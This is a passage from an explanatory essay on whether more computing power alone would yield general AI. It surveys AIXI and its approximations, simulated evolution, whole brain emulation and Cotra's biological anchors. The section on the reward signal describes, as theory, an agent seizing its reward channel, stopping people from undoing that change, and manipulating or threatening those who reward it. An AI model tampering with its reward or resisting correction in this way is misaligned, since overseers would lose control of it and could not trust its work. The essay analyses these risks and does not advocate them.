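3. On each turn, it runs all of them for up to t steps. Each outputs an action and an estimate of future reward.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The proofs keep AIXItl from choosing a bad program whose estimate of its own reward is too high. Hutter proved that, measured by these guaranteed estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. If a program for human-level AI meets these conditions, AIXItl will match it.

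The computation takes on the order of 2^l × t steps per turn, plus the time to check all the proofs. If an AGI's learning program fitted into 10 kilobytes, a few pages of code, l would be 80,000 and 2^l would be about 10^24,082. That is far more than the 10¹²⁰ lines of play involved in perfect chess. Checking the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

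AIXItl also has less obvious gaps. It might exclude a program that chooses excellent actions because no short proof shows that the program's estimates are sound. AIXItl can switch programs between turns, so each one must be able to continue from a position another program created, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, uses proofs to decide when to rewrite its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and searches for a proof that some change to its code would increase its expected reward. When it finds one, it makes the change, which may also affect the part that searches for proofs. It avoids running every short program on every turn, but it can improve only as fast as it finds proofs, and proving what a code change will do in the real world is very hard.

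### What approximations have done

Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation. They replaced both of the expensive parts.

For prediction, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict each bit from a limited number of recent bits. An efficient algorithm can average over all these models at once while still favouring simple ones. For planning, the agent samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. In the paper's largest test, a full search four moves ahead would cover up to about 2 × 10³¹ branches, and the agent usually sampled 500.

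They tested the same agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules, including mazes, tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simplified Pacman. It came close to the best possible play on the eight for which they reported the resources needed. Reaching that level took from 2,500 turns of experience for a small maze to 5 million for the poker game, with 0.1 to 12.6 seconds of computation per move. The tic-tac-toe opponent moved at random, so that game was not a demanding test.

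The Pacman test was harder because the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its play improved with more experience and more computation, as the theory predicts.

The agent's limits came from its small family of models. In Pacman, its predictions used at most 96 recent bits, which is less than four turns of play. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They also had to add random exploration, because the full calculation that makes AIXI explore by itself took too much computation.

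In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of old arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of this agent could do it. DeepMind's Agent57 came fairly close in 2020, when it beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set. But Agent57 used neural networks and was not developed from the AIXI approximation. More computing power alone would not have let the 2009 agent match Agent57's results, because it would still have predicted from a few recent turns.

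### The choice of machine

The weight AIXI gives a program depends on the program's length, which depends on the language, here the universal machine U. The choice of U hardly matters for pure prediction, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a translator of fixed length, which adds only a fixed number of errors. Hutter called AIXI "parameter-free" partly for this reason.

For an agent that acts, the choice of language can matter a lot. In the button world, suppose a different language makes R the 2-bit program and P a 4-bit one. The probabilities are then 1/6 for P, 1/6 for Q and 2/3 for R. With n presses left, the expected reward from trying B is (4n − 1)/6, which is always less than the n it would get from pressing A every time. The agent therefore presses A forever, and since A gives a reward of 1 under all three programs, the results never change the probabilities.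 If Q is true, the agent misses two thirds of the reward it could have had.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen with any computable pattern of behaviour. They constructed a "dogmatic" machine that gives a high weight to a world which looks ordinary while the agent follows the pattern but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. An agent that follows the pattern never gets evidence against this world, so it deviates only when it expects almost no reward from continuing. With a suitably chosen machine, doing nothing can score close to the maximum on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. A related construction in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

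These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a fair average over all machines and proved that the average he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring that any two machines can imitate each other using short translators doesn't help either, because a dogmatic machine that makes the agent conform whenever the agent expects more than 1% of the maximum reward can run ordinary programs with a translator of only 7 bits.

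Another reply is to make the agent explore more, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a modified agent from 2013, does. It comes to act well on average over time in every computable world, whatever the machine. But it has to take actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous, and it can meet this standard by falling into a trap, because no better action is then available.

The most practical answer is probably to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train on it, as Genewein and colleagues suggest. In the button world, a single record of somebody else pressing B would be enough to correct the agent. A bad choice of machine therefore seems unlikely to stop a real system. But the possibility of a bad choice weakens the theorem as a reason to expect general intelligence, since under some machines the theorem also holds for an agent that does nothing useful.

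### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's formula treats the agent as separate from the world. The agent sends actions to the world and receives observations from it, but nothing that happens in the world can alter how the agent chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game.

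A real AI system runs on chips that can overheat or lose power. AIXI could learn that hot chips come before low rewards, but none of its hypotheses can include a computer that does AIXI's reasoning and could break, because each hypothesis is a computable program and AIXI is not computable. Experience is also little help in avoiding fatal accidents, since the agent gets no second try. Hutter notes that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, so it would need some built-in survival skills.

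Researchers have proposed several repairs. In 2015 a group at MIRI gave AIXI and the worlds it considers access to the same hypothetical device, a "reflective oracle", so that the agent can be part of a world it reasons about. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and underappreciated, but it still assumes unlimited computation. They study a simpler repair, in which the agent applies Solomonoff's prior to its own actions as well as its observations. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, the agent can fail to learn even a world where the reward copies the last action. An adjusted version of the prior learns every deterministic world. It is still unknown whether an agent using the original prior would fail when it picks its own actions.

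Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) present the most developed extension in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent considers whole universes that contain the agent itself, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. The difficulty is that two agents predicting each other seem to need an endless chain of predictions. They prove that some predictor can reason consistently about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor.

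This changes how the agent behaves. Suppose two identical copies each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other, and each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Under standard game theory, both should betray. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it can cooperate, and both end up better off than if both had betrayed.

Since the framework allows universes that contain the agent, it could in principle include ones where the agent gets damaged. Its main results, though, are about agents that predict one another, and these agents are still idealized. The theoretical problem of embedding looks much less hopeless than it did a decade ago, but this progress has brought us little closer to something a team could build.

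### The reward signal

AIXI maximizes the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. Its designers presumably want those numbers to reflect something else, such as useful work. If the agent could take control of the channel and set every reward to the maximum, the formula would favour doing so over any amount of useful work, and would also favour stopping anyone who might undo the change.

Hutter anticipated part of this in 2003, when he wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward signal because of the long-term damage, which is also why most people avoid hard drugs. That argument works only if tampering shortens the agent's life. An agent that could secure its power supply first would not have this reason to hold back.

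An agent that seized its own reward channel might still be extremely capable, so the problem doesn't count against AIXI as a definition of ability. But some definitions of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, require a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. To get such work from AIXI, an employer would need a reward that the agent couldn't get more easily by cheating, and AIXI's formula doesn't specify one.

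### Language models as an approximation

AIXI has a predictor, which learns how the world behaves, and a planner, which uses the predictions to choose actions. Genewein and colleagues argue that pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, approximates the predictor.

A model that predicts text better can also store it in fewer bits. If the model gives the next word a probability of 1/8, it can store that word in 3 bits, and at a probability of 1/2 it needs only 1 bit. Solomonoff's predictor relies most on the shortest programs that reproduce the data, so it is an ideal compressor. Training a larger model on more text brings compression closer to that ideal, within the limits of the model and the hardware.

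The other half of the argument concerns planning. Self-AIXI, a variant from 2023, predicts its own future behaviour and looks only one step ahead for an improvement. This suggests that a good enough predictor could replace most of the planning. Developers could add explicit search and planning to such a predictor.

Some of the people making this argument, including Hutter and Legg, also created the theory, but they are fairly cautious. They say that their arguments "are neither complete nor conclusive", and that fundamental shortcomings of today's methods could still appear. The case assumes that the models are flexible enough and the training algorithms powerful enough, which is much of what is in dispute. They also list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear weaknesses of current models, and acknowledge that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern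 AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines but not how to build them.

The argument gives some theoretical reason to think that better prediction leads toward general intelligence. It doesn't establish how good the predictions must be or how large a model would have to be, so it isn't enough to determine how much computing power AGI would need.

### The five tests

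| Test | AIXI | AIXItl | Veness and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified? | As mathematics, once someone picks the machine, lifetime and reward | Yes, with the same choices plus a system of logic | Yes, as working code |
| Reason to expect general intelligence? | Best average reward under its own prior | Matches any program within its limits that has a suitable proof | None beyond small games |
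| Compute requirement stated? | No finite amount is enough | About 2^l × t per turn, plus the proof check | Seconds per move on a 2009-era workstation |
| Do smaller versions improve as predicted? | Only through approximations | Nobody has run it at a useful size | Yes, on small problems |
| What else is missing? | A computable form, a safe reward, a place in the world | A safe reward, a place in the world | Models that can handle rich data |

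AIXItl comes closest to a design for AGI that lacks only computing power. A competent programmer could write it, and if a suitable AGI program exists, AIXItl would match that program on a large enough computer. It resembles Shannon's perfect chess program, but it needs far more computation, and the reward is still a gap in its design. No improvement in chips would make it practical.

Both AIXI and AIXItl also need experience. AIXI starts with no knowledge of our world, and Hutter expects that an AIXI robot would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. It would learn from far less experience than today's systems do, but someone would still have to provide the lessons and rewards.

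## Simulating evolution or a human brain

Theorems have been proved about AIXI, but no computer can run it. Evolution produced general intelligence in humans, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts, though nobody fully understands either process. If a computer simulated either one closely enough, the result ought to be generally intelligent too, even without a theory of why.

### How much computing evolution did

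To simulate evolution, programmers would build a virtual world and fill it with simple creatures whose simulated genes determine their nervous systems. Creatures that do well would leave more offspring, each with small random changes in its genes, and the program would run until intelligent creatures appeared. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, included a version of this proposal in his 2021 sketches of what people could build with a trillion times more compute.

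Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate of the cost. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.) She counted only the computation in the animals' nervous systems. The earliest animals with neurons lived roughly 600 million years ago, which is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and Cotra rounds this to 10¹⁶. Most animals in that time were tiny, so she takes the nematode, a small worm, as typical. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive at any moment. She assumes 10²¹ and gives each one 10⁴ FLOP per second, in line with the 7,500 or so connections between neurons in the best-studied species. The total is

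10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Large brains hardly affect the result. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, a bit less than the worms' 10²⁵, and people existed for only a tiny part of the period.

Uncertainty about the number of nematodes alone moves the total by a factor of ten in either direction. An earlier estimate, from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, works out at between 10³⁸ and 10⁵¹ FLOP. Although the number comes up often in arguments about AI forecasts, Cotra says she spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of her others. Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed the criticisms in 2023 in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, but worked on it for only about ten hours a week over two months.

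Cotra's total is fourteen orders of magnitude larger than the computation in GPT-6 Astra's training run. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would need about 30 trillion years to complete it. Today's AI chips do on the order of 10¹² operations per joule, so the computation would take 10²⁹ joules, as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in 18,000 years.

Cotra expects that a deliberate search could do much better than nature. The size of an animal population depends on how many its habitat can feed, and nobody tuned it to save computation. Selection is also noisy, since an animal with excellent genes may freeze or get eaten, whereas programmers could test directly for the behaviour they want. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II better than nearly all human players, is some evidence that engineers can take such shortcuts. Its training needed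 about 10²³ FLOP, which is as much computation as the animals in Cotra's estimate perform in a hundredth of a second. She puts the chance that the machine-learning methods of 2020 would need more than evolution's total at around 10%, and thinks 25% would be defensible. But her estimate covers machine learning in general, and a simulated ecosystem could fail where another method would succeed.

### What the figure leaves out

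The 10⁴¹ FLOP covers the animals' brains but not the world they live in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* (Sempere, 2022) raises this objection. According to a guess in one reply, a graphics card per human-sized creature would be enough, and worms don't matter much. Ten billion cards at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second come to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, about half of what the nervous systems use, so on this guess simulating the world is feasible if simulating the brains is. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own card, the total would rise to around 5 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The same reply suggests that optimizing the simulation might reduce the compute needed by six orders of magnitude.

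So the estimate depends on how simple a worm's simulated environment can be while still letting evolution produce better brains, and nobody knows. In a virtual pond with too little in it, a better brain may never give an animal an advantage. Cotra adds that for ancestors with only a few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the neurons.

Programmers would also have to choose what to select for. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, and usually that isn't intelligence. Nematodes have reproduced successfully for hundreds of millions of years with a few hundred neurons. To evolve a mind, programmers would have to reward steps toward one, and the choice of steps matters a great deal. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues published an experiment with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor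 time. Programs earned extra time for performing logical operations on numbers. When simple operations earned time too, 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest one, which checks bit by bit whether two numbers are equal. When only the hardest operation earned time, none of 50 populations evolved it.

Nobody has a list of the intermediate steps to general intelligence. A poorly chosen reward also tends to produce unintended results. When Karl Sims rewarded virtual creatures for moving fast in the 1990s, some grew tall and fell over.

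### The selection effect

The basic argument is that evolution produced general intelligence, so a good enough simulation of evolution would too. Shulman and Bostrom's paper explains why this is weaker than it sounds. Intelligent life might evolve on one Earth-like planet in ten, or on only one in 10²⁰ because some step takes extraordinary luck. In a large enough universe, intelligent species would exist in both cases, and all of them would look back on an evolutionary history that succeeded. The fact that we evolved therefore doesn't show how likely a simulation would be to succeed.

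The 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate covers a single run of animal evolution, and we know only that our run produced intelligence. If one run in 10²⁰ does so, programmers should expect to need about 10²⁰ runs, or 10⁶¹ FLOP.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour theories on which more observers exist, which supports the view that it does. Under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved is barely evidence either way.

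Other species give evidence that avoids the problem. Octopuses and crows solve puzzles, and their lineages split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, when our common ancestors were much less clever. We would exist whether or not octopuses had become intelligent, so getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's level of problem-solving probably doesn't take extraordinary luck. We have no such evidence about the last stretch, to human language and culture, because as far as anybody knows it has happened only once.

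The last stretch took only a few million years, but that doesn't show it was easy. An improbable step will also look quick in hindsight, because observers exist only on planets where it happened in time. The physicist Brandon Carter worked out a simple model of this in 1983. If intelligence requires several very unlikely steps, then on the rare planets where all of them happen, they should fall at roughly even intervals, with a similar interval left before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Earth probably has about a billion years left, which suggests intervals of a billion years and four or five unlikely steps in all. On average, less than one of them would fall in the 600 million years since the first neurons. This slightly favors the proposal, since a simulation that starts with neurons would skip most of the unlikely steps, though a single remaining step could still be unlikely enough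 to make the simulation fail.

Simulated evolution does badly on the five tests. Nobody has specified the world, how genes would build brains, or the rewards. The reason to expect intelligence is that evolution produced it once, but we could only have observed a case where it succeeded. The estimate of the compute needed spans more than ten orders of magnitude, even without simulating the environment. Small versions don't improve in a way that would let us extrapolate. Thomas Ray's Tierra, an early world of self-copying programs, soon evolved parasites that used other programs' copying code, but then levelled off, like most systems of its kind. Besides compute, simulated evolution mostly lacks the knowledge needed to build a suitable world.

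### The roadmap for copying a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, sets out the standard plan for emulating a whole brain. The State of Brain Emulation Report (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes emulation, which recreates a brain's internal architecture, from simulation, which only has to match its outward behaviour.

Copying a brain takes much less understanding than inventing an intelligent system. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts, plus rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Scientists could have both without knowing how the parts produce intelligence, though they would need some theory to tell which data are relevant.

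Brain emulation assumes that some details are too fine to matter. A program that imitates an old computer can track the bits and ignore the electric currents, because the currents affect the results only through the bits. A turbulent fluid has no such cut-off, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation isn't feasible if brains turn out to be like turbulence.

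"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" divides the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into thin slices and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less, so the workshop behind the roadmap agreed on a resolution of 5 nanometres within each slice and a slice thickness of 50 nanometres. A full set of images at a slightly finer resolution would fill about a billion one-terabyte drives, even after compression.

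Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software has to line up the slices, correct for distortion and missing pieces, trace each neuron's branches from slice to slice, and find the synapses, the points where neurons connect. It then has to infer from pictures of dead tissue how strongly each synapse acts and how each cell responds. Sandberg and Bostrom list this among their main uncertainties. If pictures aren't enough, someone will have to develop a different kind of scan.

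The last stage runs the model, together with a simulated body and surroundings. A convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP per second, far less than the brain itself. The compute for the brain depends on the level of detail. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for a human brain running at normal speed, and the last column compares them with LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the November 2026 list of supercomputers. LineShine sustains 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

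| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | LineShines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Network populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1/2,000 |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's firing, each synapse's state | 10¹⁸ | 1/2 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Currents and voltages in 10,000 compartments per neuron | 10²² | 4,500 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 4.5 million |
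| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 45 million |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ | 450 million |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 5 × 10²⁴ |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to model the brain down to protein complexes. The estimate for the spiking network may be a little low, since Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs for it multiply to 10¹⁹.

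### Where compute has stopped being the shortage

Computers already exist that can run the two coarsest models in the table. LineShine is fast enough for the spiking network, and a single AI chip is enough for the other, supplying about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the low precision that AI work uses. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports Epoch AI's count of the largest AI data centres. The two biggest together match about 2.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, and all the big sites together match 15.8 million, or roughly 1.6 × 10²². In theory, the largest AI sites combined could run a human brain at the electrophysiology level in real time, though they couldn't easily work as one machine.

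An emulation also doesn't have to run in real time. At the electrophysiology level, LineShine would need about 76 minutes to simulate each second of brain activity. An emulation that slow would take about 4,500 years to do one year's work, so it wouldn't be a useful worker, but it would be fast enough to test whether the model behaves like a brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom's hardware forecasts have held up reasonably well. Their two projections of when a billion-dollar project could afford the roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per second needed to simulate the brain as a spiking network were 2008 and 2023. Frontier, in the United States, became the first supercomputer measured above that speed in 2022, and cost around $600 million.

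For simulating brains the size of a mammal's, memory and the rate at which chips can exchange data are now tighter limits than raw speed, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025), an announcement of the survey. It also mentions test runs on large clusters that approached the scale of a human brain, with simplified neurons. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the State of Brain Emulation Report's summary, identifies the main barrier as the need for "more and higher quality experimental data" rather than hardware.

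Those data are expensive. A connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which, cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, and the survey projects about $1 by 2030. Even at $1 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $86 billion. Recordings of living brains are also incomplete. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers can now record from tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about a hundred times more than 25 years ago. These recordings come close to covering the whole brain only in worms and flies.

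### The worm

The usual laboratory form of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, laid out the same way in every animal. Biologists published a map of the wiring in 1986. If emulation mainly needed computing power, this worm should have been the first animal emulated.

In 2021 a critic of Kokotajlo's brain-based sketch, a plan to scan a brain roughly and search for settings that make the copy work, put a price on the same project for the worm. A standard detailed model of one neuron, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, takes about 1.2 million FLOP per simulated second. The calculation then goes as follows:

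- 302 neurons × 1.2 million ≈ 3.6 × 10⁸ FLOP per second of worm time.
- One day has 86,400 seconds, so a worm-day takes about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP.
- The scan doesn't reveal every property of the neurons, so the programmers search. They run 100 candidate brains for a day each, vary the best ones, and repeat for 100 generations, which makes 10,000 worm-days.
- The total is about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly $3 at the prices of the time.

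A single current AI chip would finish the search in about five minutes, yet nobody had faithfully simulated a worm. In 2005, Suzuki and colleagues tried a similar search, using simulated evolution to set a worm model's parameters, and got some wormlike movement. MIRI remarked in 2013 that emulation was hard to forecast without even a worm as proof of concept, even if most of the work was engineering.

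Kokotajlo replied that his sketch needed only something brain-like that worked, not a faithful copy. He also argued that small brains may be harder to model per neuron. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes may give each neuron its own instructions, and each might behave differently from all the others. The human genome can't do that because it holds only about 6 billion bits for 86 billion neurons, or 0.07 bits per neuron, while the worm's holds 200 million bits, or more than 600,000 per neuron. Human neurons must therefore follow general rules, which a modeller might learn once and apply everywhere.

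The argument seems right as far as it goes, but the critic pointed out that most genes have nothing to do with neurons, and that a hundredfold increase in difficulty would still raise the cost to only $300. Kokotajlo thought the difference might be a thousandfold at most, or $3,000. Their deeper disagreement was about hidden details. The critic expected any such project to involve many unspecified choices, some of them very hard, that people discover only by trying. The worm's history fits that view rather well. Its neurons are so small that their electrical behaviour is difficult to measure, and by 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom had already identified this as the gap.

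Worm models have improved since. In 2024 a group in Beijing modelled 136 of the neurons in detail and connected them to a simulated body, which zigzagged toward food much as real worms do. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* sets a stricter standard. The simulated worm should react to a poke or a light as a real worm would, and it should keep behaving like a worm over time without its errors piling up. No published model seems to meet that standard yet.

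### The fruit fly

Most of the progress has been with the fruit fly. An adult's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the FlyWire project released a complete wiring diagram of one in 2024, after 33 person-years of checking by hand. A laptop can supply enough compute to simulate the neurons, which need less than 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second in total, at 1.2 million each.

The simplest working model of a fly's brain, published in Nature in 2024 by Philip Shiu and colleagues, gives every neuron the same properties. It sets the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of synapses by one constant, which the team found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that a real fly needs to start feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* puts the model's accuracy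 at 95%, and other accounts give 91%. These figures cover specific tests of circuits like those for feeding and grooming, not the fly's behaviour as a whole.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body, which stretched its legs, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl. The company called the result the first emulation of a whole brain in a body that produces several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the published code covered the 2024 brain model but not the new link between brain and body.

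A lot can go wrong in the link between a brain model and a body. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's six legs, and the resulting walk was very realistic. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking, and the walking must have come from the trained network. Good behaviour in a virtual body is therefore weak evidence that the brain model is right, and the same doubt applies to any demonstration that trains its interface.

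In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reached a similar verdict on a wave of online demos in September, in which virtual flies played video games and traded cryptocurrency. He wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber demo's creator had said that it was overtrained on one music track and didn't carry over to others. Mineault also lists information that a connectome leaves out, including each synapse's exact strength and delay and each neuron's electrical properties. A new connectome that covers the fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, should help, because it includes the wiring from the brain to the muscles. But he still considers a full loop from the senses through an intact connectome to movement a research problem.

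### Mice and people

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's, and around 200 billion synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating it would take about a thousandth of the compute needed for a human brain. At the electrophysiology level, that would be 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, half the combined output of the 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list. In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute and in Japan simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. But they based the wiring on pooled data and statistical rules because no complete mouse connectome existed. The largest detailed map published by then covered a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 1/450 of the brain.

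Eon Systems said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by the lead author of the 2025 survey, more cautiously suggests that the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, and that emulating mice and humans would take enormous investment.

Mammals pose another difficulty besides scale. Mineault points out that a fly's wiring is much the same from one animal to the next and largely determines what the circuits do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does comes from learning. A model that copies a fly's reflexes may work without learning, but an AGI has to learn. A human emulation would therefore need correct rules for how synapses change with experience, and a scan of a dead brain shows only their state at one moment.

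### How far the brain proposal gets

Brain emulation has a stronger argument for why it would produce general intelligence than any other proposal so far. People have general intelligence, and a good enough copy of a person's brain would do what the person does, provided that computers can reproduce the relevant physics and the finest details don't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation with a specific person's memories and skills from one that has only the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity. The second would be enough for AGI by almost any definition, whether or not it was conscious.

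However, the proposal isn't fully specified. Sandberg and Bostrom called their roadmap a first draft and left open the level of detail the simulation needs, so the compute requirement could be anywhere from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second on the workshop's majority view. Experiments could settle the level, and they suggest running them on small systems such as the retina, but nobody could start building from the roadmap alone.

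The strongest reason for doubt is the record of attempts to emulate smaller brains. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacles to attempting an emulation of an invertebrate. Eighteen years later, models reproduce particular behaviours of worms and flies. These models have improved as data came in, which is consistent with the roadmap, but progress has been much slower than the hardware alone would have allowed. Sandberg and Bostrom also described a sharper test, in which researchers would train a snail or an insect to do something, scan its brain and check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

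A human brain emulation still lacks a scan of a whole human brain, a proven way to work out the working properties of neurons from that scan, and the rules by which the emulated brain would keep learning. Enough money could probably buy the scan, but the other two still need research. Emulation at the finer levels of detail would also need a faster computer.

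## The methods of 2020 with a trillion times more computing power

Emulating a brain and simulating evolution both try to copy how nature produced intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report supplied the 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate for evolution, instead used nature to roughly estimate how much compute developers would need to train a model that changed the world, assuming they kept training large models with the machine-learning methods of 2020. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo asked what people could build with those methods if they had a trillion times more compute. Both were asking, about as directly as anyone has, whether compute was all that was missing.

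### Six ways to estimate the compute

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked Cotra for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. She defined her target as a "transformative model", a single trained model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running. This defines the model by its effects, so it doesn't exactly match any definition of AGI, though a system that could do most paid work would probably qualify.

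The case for focusing on compute looked good at the time. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary on which Cotra gave feedback, notes that many successful methods, such as convolutional networks, were developed decades before there was enough compute for them to succeed. It also estimates that training compute had grown about 10 billion-fold since 2010, while image-recognition algorithms had become only 44 times more efficient since 2012.

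To estimate the compute required, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Nobody knows what should count as training a brain, so she worked out six answers.

The lowest estimate counts the computation a human brain performs in one lifetime. A person of 32 has lived about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second their brain has performed about 10²⁴ FLOP. This seemed too low to Cotra, because DeepMind had already used a tenth of that on AlphaStar, its StarCraft player, without getting anything transformative, and because engineers' products are often much less efficient than nature's. Cotra settled on a median of 10²⁸ FLOP.

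Three of the answers use a neural network that needs about as much compute per second of experience as a brain does. (For a language model, a second of experience is the three or four words a person reads in that time.) Such a network has a huge number of parameters, and the compute needed to set them depends on the effective horizon length. This is Cotra's term for how much experience the system must go through before it is clear whether a small change to its parameters made it better or worse. The effect is clear at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months to show for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered values from one second to 10⁹ seconds and regarded the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

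At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the 10³² FLOP for a short horizon would be enough for around three billion years of experience. A person could read GPT-3's training text in two or three thousand years.

The genome route gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. These parameters work like genes, which affect how a creature learns, so a single round of feedback takes years. The last route counts all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons.

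| Route | What has to happen in training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes of experience | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A faster version of evolution's search | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
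| Evolution | What all animals computed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

Epoch AI lists weights of 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. Kokotajlo, working from the report itself, counted a total of 35% on routes that need less computing power than the medium horizon and 35% on those that need more. His totals add up only if the short horizon has 20% and the long one 15%, so the table uses those figures.

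Half of the medium-horizon weight brings the running total to 50%, so the overall median should lie near the median for that route. Kokotajlo measured the overall median on Cotra's graph with a ruler and got about 10³⁵ FLOP. The trillion comes from dividing this by the roughly 10²³ FLOP that GPT-3 and AlphaStar each used.

### From a price to a date

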